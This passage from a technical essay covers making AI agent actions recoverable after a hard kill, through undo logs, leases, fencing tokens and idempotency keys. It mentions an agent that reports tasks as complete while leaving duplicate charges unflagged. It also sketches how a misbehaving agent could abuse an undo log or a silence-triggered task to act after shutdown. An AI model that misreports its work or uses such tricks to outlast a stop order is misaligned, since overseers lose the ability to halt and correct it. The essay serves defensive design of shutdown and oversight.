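The residue can also affect people who had nothing to do with the original action. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a flight with 95 of its 100 seats reserved. One customer books the last five, so the system turns down another who asks for three. When the first customer cancels, the number of reserved seats returns to 95 and the database is consistent. Without the first booking, the second customer would have got her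 seats and the number would be 98. Korth and colleagues find this acceptable because compensation only has to produce a consistent state. But the second customer is still worse off than if the task had never started, which counts as harm.

### What undo leaves behind

For a designer, the useful way to grade an action is by its residue.

| Residue | Action | Undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
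| Nothing | The agent edits a private file | Put back the saved copy | Nothing |
| A cost | The agent books a hotel room | Cancel the booking | A 40-dollar cancellation fee |
| A lasting change | The agent emails a customer that her order has fallen through, and she reads it | Send a correction | She knows what the email said, and may have bought elsewhere |

Compensation is weakest in the last row, which is why it let 400 of 500 invalid messages out in the Atomix tests.

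An action can become harder to undo after the agent dies. Suppose the hotel lets guests cancel for free until 6 pm, charges 40 dollars until midnight, and after that keeps the full price of 200 dollars. If the agent dies at 5 pm, an undo within the hour costs nothing, but by the next morning the company has lost 200 dollars. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen notes that Gmail allows 30 seconds to unsend a message and that Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. miclchen also points out that the loss need not be financial, since an employer who withdraws a job offer loses a great deal of trust.

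Exact undo seems to be rare among the tools that agents use. *Can You Undo It?* rates 536 tools from 20 tool servers and places 203 outside the read-only class. Of those 203, 31 are in the class that requires exact restoration, 18 are in the class that accepts a bounded difference, and 115 are in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with an AI assistant, 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe.

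### Writing down the inverse first

An undo that survives a hard kill needs a log of inverses, meaning the actions that would reverse or offset what the agent has done. For a hotel booking it could work like this:

1. The booking tool saves the inverse in a log outside the agent's process: "cancel booking TRIP-7 at this hotel".
2. The tool books the room under the reference TRIP-7.
3. The tool marks the entry as done and adds the hotel's reply.
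4. If a kill ends the run, a separate process reads the log and runs the inverses, newest first.

If the task finishes normally, the harness closes the log and the inverses never run.

The order of the first two steps matters most. The table compares this design with two simpler ones for an agent that books a refundable room and then a refundable flight.

| When the kill comes | Inverse saved before acting | Inverse saved after acting | Inverse only in the agent's memory |
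|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the tool sends the hotel request | The undo process tries to cancel a room that nobody booked | Nothing to undo | Nothing to undo |
| Just after the hotel books the room | The undo process cancels the room | The room stays booked, and the log doesn't mention it | The room stays booked |
| After both bookings and all log entries | The undo process cancels the flight, then the room | The undo process cancels the flight, then the room | Both stay booked |

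Saving the inverse after the booking passes ordinary tests, because it fails only if the agent is killed in the short gap between the booking and the log entry. Keeping the inverse in memory works whenever a booking fails and the agent keeps running, so a designer who tests only failed bookings will never see the problem.

If the tool saves the inverse first, the undo process will sometimes try to cancel something that doesn't exist, so the inverse has to be harmless when there is nothing to undo. The inverse also has to refer to a booking that hasn't been made yet, so the tool should choose the booking reference itself. If the hotel accepts only its own booking numbers, the log entry needs enough detail, such as the guest's name and the dates, for the undo process to find the booking.

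If the hotel gets the cancellation before the dead agent's booking request, it can return "not found" and still make the booking afterward. The undo process should therefore not close an entry that lacks a result when it gets "not found", and has to check again later.

The inverses should run newest first because later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose the agent raises a price from 10 dollars to 12, and then from 12 to 15. The log contains "set the price to 10" and then "set the price to 12". Running these newest first returns the price to 10, while running them oldest first leaves it at 12.

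### From sagas to agents

The idea comes from databases. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a transaction that would delay others for too long into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database system, not the program that started the job, guarantees that either all the short transactions complete or compensating transactions repair the partial run. An agent's tools need the same separation. Other users can see and act on the early steps before the saga finishes, so compensation can leave behind effects like the lost airline seats.

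Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were probably the first to build undo into a system for running a language model's actions, *GoEX*. They argue that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code behind it. GoEX therefore acts first and lets the user revert the action afterwards. To revert an action, GoEX looks up its inverse in a table. A developer can fill the table in advance, or the model can propose an inverse for each new kind of call. If the table has no match, the model writes an inverse on the spot.

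That last option suits a hard kill badly because, if an operator killed the agent over the model's misjudgment, the same model would write the repair. Patil and colleagues recognise that generated inverses are not guaranteed to work, and they let developers restrict the agent to calls with a known inverse. For databases, GoEX can also avoid the need for an inverse by leaving the transaction open until the user approves it. A database normally rolls back an open transaction when the connection dies, so a hard kill would undo the unapproved changes, though other users may have to wait while the transaction is open. GoEX cannot undo a sent email, so it falls back on limiting which services the agent can reach.

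Later systems prepare the inverses earlier. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes its compensating actions when it builds the plan, before anything runs. But preparing them early doesn't help if the record is lost when the agent is killed. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) observes that in GoEX and several related designs, the recovery record stays inside the runtime that wrote it.

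### STRATUS: no undo, no action

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents that repair cloud services. The system lets an agent change something only if a matching undo exists. It blocks some destructive commands and makes others recoverable, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume when an agent tries to delete it.

The agent works in transactions of up to 20 commands. STRATUS records the state *s*<sub>pre</sub> before a transaction and compares it with the state *s*<sub>post</sub> afterwards. It measures the severity *μ* of each state as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. It keeps the changes only if the system has not crashed and

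*μ*(*s*<sub>post</sub>) ≤ *μ*(*s*<sub>pre</sub>).

An undo agent reverses a stack of recorded actions, starting with the most recent, and makes no decisions of its own. In one example, the repair agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and undoing the actions brings it back to 15.

The rule limits severity only before and after each transaction, so a hard kill of STRATUS in the middle of that repair could leave the service at a severity of 24 until something else ran the undo. Chen and colleagues did not kill STRATUS in their experiments, which measured whether undo helps a running agent fix faults. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for the comparison below.

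| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab, 13 problems solved | ITBench, 18 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 9 |

Undoing failed repairs made a large difference on AIOpsLab, where they made the next attempt harder, but it made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the problems STRATUS solved on ITBench, the fault the researchers had injected disappeared when the agent restarted the failing program, so there was little damage to undo. These results show that undo can matter a great deal, but they cover too few problems to establish how often it will.

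There is even less evidence on undo as a safety measure. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that researchers often describe rollback but almost never measure it.

### Restate's rollback pattern

Builders can already get much of this from commercial software. Restate makes a system that records a program's steps so that the program can survive crashes. Restate's *Rollback on Failures* shows an AI travel agent that books a hotel and then a flight. Each tool adds its cancellation to a list before it makes the booking. If a step fails permanently, such as when no flight is available, the program runs the listed cancellations in reverse order.

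In Restate's sample code, the list is an ordinary variable in the program's memory, so a kill erases it. Restate then restarts the program and replays its recorded steps, which rebuilds the list but also sets the agent running again. This helps after a power cut, but not when an operator has killed the agent deliberately. To stop the agent and cancel the trip, the operator has to end the run with an error that triggers the rollback, or run the cancellations from a separate program.

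### When the undo goes wrong

The undo process can also die. Suppose it cancels the flight but dies before recording the cancellation. When it restarts, it sends the same cancellation again, the airline replies that the booking no longer exists, and the process moves on to the room. If the inverse had been "refund 120 dollars", the second attempt could have paid the customer twice. Restate therefore advises developers to make each compensation safe to repeat, including when the thing it should remove is already gone.

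Korth and colleagues add that a compensation must finish once it has begun, because abandoning it makes no sense. The log should therefore also record the decision to undo, so that a restarted process can finish the job. Stopping halfway can be worse than never starting. If an agent changed a supplier's bank account to a wrong number and then corrected it, running the inverses newest first briefly restores the wrong number. A kill at that moment would leave it in place, and the next payment could go to a stranger.

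### Someone else's later change

An undo can also destroy work that other people have done since the agent acted. *Can You Undo It?* reports tests of three ways to recover a file that an agent had edited. Restoring the whole saved file erased any edits other people had made since. A second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it after the agent. A three-way merge kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

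In a database test from the same paper, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's work by deleting the table returned the database to its exact state before the agent started, but it also deleted the other person's row. A check that compared the database with the saved copy would have reported success.

Compensation can avoid this if it reverses only the agent's contribution. Suppose a shop has 100 lamps in stock, the agent reserves five, and an employee then sells three, which leaves 92. Setting the stock back to 100 would erase the sale. Adding five gives 97, which is correct. Korth and colleagues prove more generally that if the compensation commutes with everybody else's later operations, meaning that the order makes no difference, the final state is the same as if the original action had never happened.

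An undo that adds five lamps back to the shop's stock is not safe to repeat. If the undo process dies after adding them and then tries again, the shop's records show 102 lamps instead of 97. Setting the stock to 100 is safe to repeat but overwrites other people's changes. To avoid both problems, the stock system has to add the five lamps and, in the same transaction, record that it has carried out this particular undo. It can then reject the second attempt.

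Locks help only while they are held. STRATUS allows only one of its own agents to make changes at a time, but after a kill, a human engineer may start repairing the service before anyone runs the undo. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching a task's identifier to every system the task touches, so that an undo can find its changes. The paper leaves coordinated rollback across different systems as an open problem.

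### Missing permissions and failed inverses

An operator who kills a misbehaving agent will probably revoke its credentials at the same time. If the undo process uses those credentials to cancel a hotel booking, the hotel will refuse. The undo process therefore needs its own permission, limited to actions such as cancelling the bookings in the log. *Agent libOS* similarly treats any compensation as a new operation that needs separate authorisation.

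Some actions remove the right to reverse them. If the agent transfers a shared folder to an outside partner, only the partner can give it back. The log may contain the correct undo step, but nobody at the company can run it. The tool should treat such a transfer as irreversible and hold it for approval.

An inverse can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation has its own dependencies and failures. The airline's system may be down, or its cancellation deadline may have passed. The undo process can retry for a while, but then it must either continue with the other inverses or stop. If the airline refuses to cancel a 400-dollar flight, the traveller may prefer to keep the trip, and cancelling the hotel would leave her without a place to stay.

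If the airline offers cancellation previews, the undo process can request one before it cancels anything. Otherwise it should run only the inverses that make sense on their own, and pass the rest to a person with the booking references, the deadlines and the cost of doing nothing.

### Does undo disobey the stop order?

An operator who kills an agent wants it to stop acting. If another program then cancels bookings, moves money and deletes files to undo what the agent did, the system is arguably still running. The operator may not know yet what went wrong and may want everything left alone while she finds out, and an undo could destroy the evidence.

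A misbehaving agent could also use the log to act after it is killed. If the model can write the inverses, it could record "delete the customer database" as the inverse of a small edit, and killing the agent would then trigger the deletion.

A designer can answer much of this by restricting the undo in four ways:

- The inverses are fixed in advance. The tool's developer writes them, and the model can neither add nor edit one.
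- The undo is bounded. It can touch only what the log lists, up to a set number of actions and a set amount of money.
- No model takes part. An ordinary program runs the list, as in STRATUS.
- A person starts it, after seeing the list.

Leaving the model out of recovery may also save time and money. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) adds log-based compensation to existing agent software. Its developers report that on complex problems it is at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery by a language model, in both speed and the amount of text the model has to process. Their comparison gives little evidence about whether the undo is safe after a kill.

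With these restrictions, undo is easy to defend in a case like Yue's inbox. The program can move a trashed message back without using any judgment, and a mistake would do her little harm. She could look at the list and press a button to undo the trashing.

The defence is weaker when the right inverse depends on what has happened since. Suppose an agent mistakenly removes a contractor's access to a folder on Monday, and an operator then kills the agent. The contract ends on Wednesday. An undo on Thursday would restore access that the contractor should no longer have. The undo is wrong even though the developer chose the inverse in advance, it is one small action, and no model is involved. The person who starts the undo might catch the problem if the list of actions to undo has three entries, but will probably miss it if the list has 300.

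Fixing the form of an undo action doesn't make its details safe. A tool may allow only "restore the previous value", but an agent that can make several edits has some control over what that value is. A spending limit reduces the possible damage but doesn't rule it out.

Waiting for a person also costs money when nobody is on duty. If a monitor kills the agent at 5 pm on a Sunday and free cancellation ends at 6 pm, the company pays for the room because the operator doesn't see the alert until Monday morning. The company could let the program run cheap, harmless inverses, such as a free cancellation, without asking, and hold everything else for a person. But then a program acts after the stop order with no one watching, and the only human decision behind it was made weeks earlier.

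## Leases: permissions and resources that expire on their own

A lease is a right or resource that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. A killed agent sends no renewals, so its leases run out even if nobody knows it was killed. For much of what an agent holds, a designer can use leases instead of an undo program, which has to run after the kill and requires somebody to decide whether it should.

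*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for file servers. Workstations kept local copies of files to save time, so the server had to stop anyone from changing a file while another workstation relied on its copy. The server gave each workstation a lease of, say, ten seconds. Until the lease ran out, the server would not accept a change to the file without that workstation's approval. If the workstation had crashed, the server waited out the remaining seconds and then accepted the change.

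The server sets the lease's term, tracks the time, and ends the lease unless the holder asks for more. The lease therefore still expires if the holder is killed, because the server keeps running. If the server crashes too, it has to honour its old leases when it restarts. Gray and Cheriton suggest that it remember only the longest term it has granted and delay all changes for that long after restarting.

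### How long a right outlives the agent

If a lease lasts 60 seconds and the harness renews it every 20, the lease outlives a killed agent by 40 to 60 seconds, depending on how recently the harness renewed it. With a term *L* and a renewal interval *R*, the range is *L* − *R* to *L*. Delays and clock errors can add to this. A renewal still in transit at the kill starts a new 60-second term when it arrives, and a service whose clock runs 1% slow takes 60.6 seconds to count to 60.

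Gray and Cheriton worry more about a fast server clock or a slow client clock. Either lets a live holder keep using a right that the server has already given to someone else. The harness can allow for this by treating each lease as expired a few seconds early.

Renewals also add load to the service. If *N* holders each renew every *R* seconds, the service gets *N*/*R* requests a second, so 10,000 leases renewed every 20 seconds produce 500 requests a second.

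| Term | Renewed every | Right outlives the agent by | Renewals per second for 10,000 leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 to 15 seconds | 2,000 |
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 40 to 60 seconds | 500 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 40 to 60 minutes | 8 |

Cutting the exposure to a quarter takes four times as many renewals, but longer terms soon stop saving much. Renewing every 20 seconds instead of every 5 saves 1,500 requests a second, and renewing every 20 minutes saves only 492 more. Gray and Cheriton found a similar pattern using a trace of real file use. A ten-second term cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of its level with no lease, and longer terms gained little.

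A short term can end a healthy agent's lease, because the service can't tell a dead agent from one it can't reach. With the 60-second lease, a network fault of just over 20 seconds can block the renewals due at 20 and 40 seconds, and the lease ends while the agent is still running. If the harness retries every second after a failed renewal, only a fault of about 40 seconds or more can end the lease. A killed agent's rights also last at least about 40 seconds after its death. Lengthening the lease to tolerate longer faults would keep those rights in place for longer too.

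A lease that expires early affects a run much as a kill would. If an agent's billing permission expires after it starts a customer's new plan but before it cancels the old one, the customer has two plans, and the agent can't fix this until it gets the permission back. Tools that are safe under a hard kill between those two steps are also safe if the permission expires there.

The component that renews a lease must stop when the agent is killed. If a tool server renews the lease and keeps running after the kill, the lease may never expire. The model is also a poor choice for this job, because it may spend a minute on one reply and miss two renewals. The harness can renew the lease in the background while the model works.

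### What an agent can hold on lease

| What the agent holds | What happens at expiry | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | The service refuses new calls | Calls it has already accepted go ahead |
| A lock on a file | Another agent can take the lock | A late write from the dead agent may arrive |
| A reservation | The hotel releases the room | A traveller may be counting on it |
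| A rented server | The cloud provider switches it off | Results stored only on that server may be lost |
| A background job | A supervisor outside the agent ends it | The job may stop halfway through a file |
| A scheduled task | The scheduler drops it | It may run several times first |
| Draft changes | The right to commit them ends | Somebody has to approve finished work again |

Leases can save a lot of money on resources billed by the hour. Suppose an operator kills an agent at 6 pm on Friday and it leaves behind a server that costs 3 dollars an hour. If a colleague finds the server at 9 am on Monday, it will have cost 189 dollars since the kill. A one-hour lease would have limited that cost to 3 dollars at most. The cloud provider, or a separate program with permission to delete servers, has to enforce the lease, because a timer inside the agent would stop when the agent was killed.

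Many credentials already expire, but often slowly. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes for access tokens under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting a program act on an account. It describes an operator who stops a coding agent while 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens keep pushing faulty code.

In a design by Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, the parent agent issues a signed heartbeat every 10 seconds, and each sub-agent must attach a recent one to every proof of identity. The service checks the heartbeat with a stored key and its own clock, so it doesn't have to contact a central authority. When the parent dies, its sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which matches one hour divided by 40 seconds.

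The service cannot distinguish a network fault between parent and sub-agents from a deliberate stop. Deochake adds buffers and optional grace periods, and reports that wrongful refusals then fall to 0.01% even when the network loses many packets. A grace period presumably also lets a dead agent's sub-agents keep working longer.

A lease's length can depend on how much damage the permission could do. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent can hold an extra read permission for up to 60 minutes and an extra write permission for up to 20. The issuer withdraws each permission at expiry without needing the agent's cooperation. Any credential the agent obtains with a permission must expire no later than that permission. Otherwise, an agent in the nineteenth minute of a write lease could request a key valid for a day and keep it after the lease ended.

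Short terms matter most for tokens that services can check offline. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that such tokens are hard to revoke immediately, because services don't consult a central system when an agent uses one. It also notes that the main token formats don't record what should happen if someone revokes a permission after the agent has acted on it. An expiring lease can therefore stop a half-finished task without giving anyone instructions or permission to repair it.

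A system can also withdraw permissions as soon as a subtask is over, so that fewer remain if the agent is killed. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this with coding agents in *Lingering Authority*. His system refused all ten later attempts to reuse a permission, while a version that left permissions in place allowed all ten. A system can instead limit the number of actions, as in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026). This limits the damage a running agent can do, but a killed agent uses up no more actions, so the permission would stay open to any program it left behind. The paper notes that a deployment can combine an action limit with a deadline.

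Kleppmann (2016) points out that locks need a time limit too, because a crashed program could otherwise hold one forever. He warns that a live program can pause for longer than the limit and then go on writing without noticing that it has lost the lock. In *LeaseGuard* (2026), a broker (a program between the agents and the system) protects a running service's processes, locks and network ports from interference by other agents. The broker checks the holder's health as well as its lease, and treats the lease as stale if the holder is unhealthy. This can free a dead agent's lock sooner, but a leftover process that still looks healthy could keep it.

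The standing approval for draft changes in Zhao's Aegis OS also expires on its own. The agent doesn't have to renew it, so if an operator kills the agent 10 minutes into a one-hour approval, 50 minutes remain. During that time, a restarted agent with the same identity might be able to commit the draft without asking. The kill command should withdraw the approval immediately, with the time limit as a backup.

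### When a write arrives after the lease has ended

A lock can expire on time and still fail to protect a file, because a request sent during the lease may arrive after it expires. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which packets took about 90 seconds to arrive. His remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time someone acquires the lock and that the holder sends with every write.

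Suppose two agents take turns managing a delivery schedule:

1. Agent A acquires the lock and gets the number 33. It sends a request to move a delivery to Friday, and an operator kills it.
2. The request is stuck in the network, and A's lease runs out.
3. Agent B acquires the lock and gets the number 34. It moves the delivery to Saturday and tells the customer.
4. A's request arrives with the number 33. The schedule service has already seen 34, so it refuses the request.

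Without the numbers, the service would move the delivery back to Friday while the customer expects it on Saturday. Agent A could not have prevented this by checking its lease just before sending, because the delay came afterwards, so only the service can refuse the late write. Hazelcast documents the same arrangement for its lock, which a holder loses if it misses heartbeats.

The service can refuse A's number, 33, only after it has received a higher one. If A's request had arrived after B took the lock but before B's first write, the service would have accepted it. After a permanent kill, there may be no agent B to send a higher number, so the kill command should send one to the service.

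*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a gateway that works this way. Once a controller has installed a new number, the gateway rejects new requests with an older one, but installing the number doesn't cancel requests the gateway has already accepted. Agent software needs a barrier like this outside itself because, as Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop*, a tool's effect could still happen in some widely used frameworks after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

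Some locks shouldn't expire while a call's outcome is unknown. If a dead agent may have paid an invoice and its lock is released after 60 seconds, another agent may pay it again. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), a lease on an uncertain call stays in force, even if the coordinating program crashes, until a signed record settles the outcome or the service commits a newer version. This protects against a second payment but gives up the main advantage of a lease, because the lock no longer opens on its own.

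### The expired state has to be the safe one

Ending a right can do more harm than leaving it in place, depending on the right and sometimes on how far the task has got. Everything so far applies only when ending the right does less harm.

Suppose a hotel holds a room until 6 pm while an agent looks for a flight. If an operator kills the agent, the hotel releases the room at six and charges nothing, so the traveller is no worse off than if the task had never started. But if the agent had already bought the flight and told her about the room, she will arrive in another city with nowhere to sleep. The agent therefore has to turn the hold into a permanent booking before anyone relies on it.

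Suppose an agent opens a firewall port for an hour so that a contractor can copy a database. When the lease ends, the firewall closes the port, which restores the original protection. The designer has to check that closing the port also ends connections that are already open, since some firewalls check only new ones. Ending a connection may interrupt the copy, so the contractor's software should discard a partial copy.

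The same lease is dangerous if the agent used the firewall to block an attacker, because the attacker can get back in when the block expires. It is safer for the block to stay until a person lifts it. But a block based on a false alarm could shut out a customer all weekend, so the firewall should alert someone when the agent that set the block stops responding.

Sometimes it is unsafe either to let a permission expire or to leave the last command in force. Suppose an agent runs the boiler in an apartment building in January, and the boiler shuts off unless its permission to run is renewed. Killing the agent would switch off the heat within a minute, and the pipes could freeze by morning. If the boiler instead kept following the agent's last command, it might run at full power all night.

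The designer should put the lease on the agent's control of the temperature setting, not on the heat itself. When the lease ends, an ordinary thermostat, separate from the agent, takes over and keeps the building at 18 degrees. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, says that when a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. A hard kill leaves no time to arrange that, so the thermostat has to be installed, running and tested beforehand. After a kill, the building goes without active control for at most the term of the lease, which it can easily tolerate. Some systems can't tolerate even that gap, or have no simple replacement, and a lease does not make them safe to stop.

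### When silence starts an action

The reverse arrangement, in which a program starts an action when it stops hearing from the agent, is often useful. For example, a remote router can restore its old settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones within ten minutes, so a mistake won't lock her out permanently.

Automatic restarts work the same way. In *Wactorz* (2026), a system whose agents run code written by a language model, a supervisor restarts a crashed agent with its saved state. After repeated crashes it waits longer between attempts, up to an hour, but keeps trying, because otherwise the agent would stay down until someone noticed. Agents created while the system is running also come back after a reboot. This is sensible after a power cut or a broken connection. But with any such supervisor, if an operator ends the agent's process without notifying the supervisor, the agent may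 be running again an hour later.

An undo program that starts when the agent goes silent has a similar weakness. If a network fault cuts off a healthy travel-booking agent for a minute, the undo program could cancel the hotel while the agent is buying the flight. The undo program should instead wait for a record that someone killed the run. If it has to start without one, the services should first block further requests from the old agent, using the same numbers that protect the delivery schedule.

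Lu considers a more dangerous case, in which a program starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Killing the agent at any point can then set off the task and cause harm, even when no call is in progress. Operators who don't know about the trigger will set it off by accident, and knowing about it may make them hesitate to stop an agent that is doing damage.

Lu's rule is to disable the trigger before stopping the agent, which requires knowing that the trigger exists. The environment therefore has to record every task an agent starts, delegates or schedules, and keep the record where no agent can change it. A shutdown controller uses the record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. A separate verifier then checks for anything still running or waiting to run. If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work.

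With the record in place, a single kill command can switch off the triggers and then immediately end the process. A power cut ends the process without switching off the triggers, so the scheduler should also require every task an agent creates to use that agent's leased credential. If the credential expires within 60 seconds and the trigger waits five minutes, the task starts without permission to do anything. If the trigger waits only 30 seconds, the credential may still work, so the scheduler should reject any trigger with a delay shorter than the lease. These rules can't control a trigger on an outside system that has its own credentials, so the tools should not let the agent create one.

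## Idempotent calls and actions whose outcome is unknown

Once the agent has sent a request, an expired lease can't cancel it. The worst time for a kill is therefore after the agent sends a request that changes something but before the harness records a reply. A person, a clean-up program or a restarted agent then has to decide whether to send the request again, without being able to tell from the log whether it took effect.

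Suppose the agent was charging a customer 120 dollars, and her account shows no new charge. The request may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or the charge may have gone through but not shown up yet.

Applied to this payment, the scoring in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives the following number of charges for each choice once everything has settled.

| What the survivor does | The request was lost | It is still on its way | It went through but doesn't show yet |
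|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it again as a new request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't send it again | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends it again under its original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row gives exactly one charge whatever happened to the first request.

### Calls that are safe to repeat

Some calls are safe to repeat without a key. If the service carries out "set ticket 31 to closed" five times, the ticket is still just closed, but carrying out "add a comment to ticket 31" five times can leave five comments. According to Shopify, which runs software for online shops, requests that update or delete something are generally idempotent by definition, and requests that process card payments accept keys. Tool designers can often make a call safe to repeat by changing what it does, for example by replacing "create an order" with "create or replace order 5183".

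Repeating such a call can overwrite a later change by someone else, such as a colleague reopening the ticket, just as setting the stock of lamps back to 100 can. The original request could do the same if it commits late, even if nobody resends it. A version check like the one for previews prevents both.

### Calls that carry a key

For a charge or an email, the caller attaches an idempotency key. If the key is new, the service carries out the request and saves the key with its reply. If the service has already saved that key, it returns the saved reply and does nothing else. The service should save the key in the same transaction as the change, as with returning the lamps to stock. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* warns that it isn't always easy to build a service where every request works this way.

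Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says the payment company accepts a key on every POST request, the type that creates or changes something. If a caller reuses a key with different details, such as a new amount, Stripe returns an error. If the first request is still running when a second arrives with the same key, the caller can get a conflict error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says to wait and retry with the same key, since a new key could start a second payment.

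Many services offer nothing like this. The IETF's draft standard, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), warns that a client can't assume a server will respect a key unless the client already knows that it does. A mail service that ignores keys will accept the same email twice and report success both times.

### Why checking first is not enough

Without an idempotency key, checking whether an action happened and resending only if it didn't can't guarantee that the action takes effect exactly once if requests can arrive late and the delay has no known limit. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*

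Suppose an agent asks a mail service that doesn't support idempotency keys to send an invoice at noon, and the harness is killed before a reply arrives. The request may have been lost, or it may be stuck in a queue, in which case the invoice will go out at two o'clock. A clean-up program then takes over, with a rule that guarantees delivery by half past twelve.

If the request was lost, the program has to resend it by half past twelve, since nothing else will deliver the invoice. If the request is stuck, the evidence available to the program until then is the same, with no result in the log and an empty Sent folder. A rule based only on that evidence must therefore resend in this case too. The original also goes out at two o'clock, and the customer receives two invoices.

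Moving the program's deadline to three o'clock doesn't help, because the request could be stuck until four. In general, let *T* be the time within which the rule guarantees to finish the job, *λ* the delay before a finished action shows up in the records, and *δ* the time the original request spends in the queue. The rule produces a duplicate whenever

*δ* > *T* + *λ*.

The proof leaves two options. If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than *Δ* after the caller gives up, the survivor can wait for *Δ* + *λ* and then check reliably. Alternatively, the survivor can never resend, which prevents duplicates but means the task may not finish. This is sometimes the right choice after a kill, because an incomplete task can be harmless. Leaving a newsletter unsent does little damage, for example, though leaving a flight cancellation notice unsent may do a lot.

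Li's second proposition is that keys remove the problem. It assumes that the service acts on each key at most once, answers repeats with the original reply, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The survivor resends with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, so the effect happens at least once. It happens at most once because the original, the repeats and any copy that the network delivers by mistake all carry the same key.

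Real services meet these assumptions only partly. Version 1 of Stripe's API saves error replies too. If the first attempt ended in a server error, the card may or may not have been charged, and every repeat under the same key returns that error, so the survivor has to look up the payment. Version 2 instead tries to complete the failed work when the call is repeated. Services also delete keys after a while, which the proof does not allow for.

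### How current models behave

Li tested agents in LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents do office jobs, such as billing three customers and notifying the finance team, and each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. The sandbox causes a fault in one of the agent's writes and keeps its own ledger of everything that took effect. A charge that the agent later refunds still counts as a duplicate. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, in a minimal harness and three production ones (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI).

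The first column of figures below pools six frontier models. The other two pool four models, one of them weaker, before and after Li changed the tools to accept a key for every write that wasn't already safe to repeat.

| What went wrong | Frontier models, original tools | Four models, original tools | Four models, keys on every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The write succeeded but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
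| The write succeeded but the service returned an error | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still in flight | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% |

After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the first request had gone through before resending it. This works when only the reply was lost, but if the request is still in flight, the check finds nothing and the agent sends a second one. GPT-6 Astra did best in this case, yet 25% of its runs still ended with a duplicate, compared with 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check, so only an idempotency key sent with the first request can prevent the duplicate.

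Some agents did wait before resending, but all 123 that waited at least a minute caused a duplicate. Nearly all were relying on records that update with a delay, and they counted that delay from the timeout. In LIMBO, a late request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it, and an email can take another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. An agent that gets a timeout after 30 seconds and then waits two minutes checks the folder two and a half minutes after sending, but the email may not appear until three and a half minutes after sending.

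Frontier models caused fewer duplicates when they had no records to check (13%) than when the records were always current (28%) or lagged (31%). Without records, they asked a human operator in 87% of runs. Adding a status check to an unsafe tool may therefore make duplicates more likely, unless the check also reports requests that are still waiting.

With keys available on every write, agents attached them in 98% of runs without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Li also examined the cases where an agent resent a late request under the new tools. In 432 cases the agent reused the original key, and there were no duplicates. In 56 cases the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In the other two cases the agent had changed the key, for example by appending "-retry1", and both ended in a duplicate.

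The choice of harness made little difference to duplicate rates, which ranged from 26% to 30% on the original tools. But when a layer beneath the model automatically resent failed requests without reporting the retries to the model, as many software libraries do by default, the share of runs in which each effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Someone reading those reports after a kill would have no reason to look for a second charge.

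All the services were simulated, and Li chose the faults and delays. The percentages therefore measure how agents react to a fault, and an operator can't use them to estimate how many duplicates to expect in a month. The agents also kept running throughout. An agent that takes over after a kill is missing the same reply, but it usually has more time.

### Waiting is cheaper after a kill

Li also tested a wrapper that holds back any repeated request for a set time and then checks the records. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave exactly one effect in 99% of runs, a higher rate than keys achieved. When the delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour raised the rate only to 84%, and each run took 50 minutes on average. With keys on every write, agents reached 92% in under a minute.

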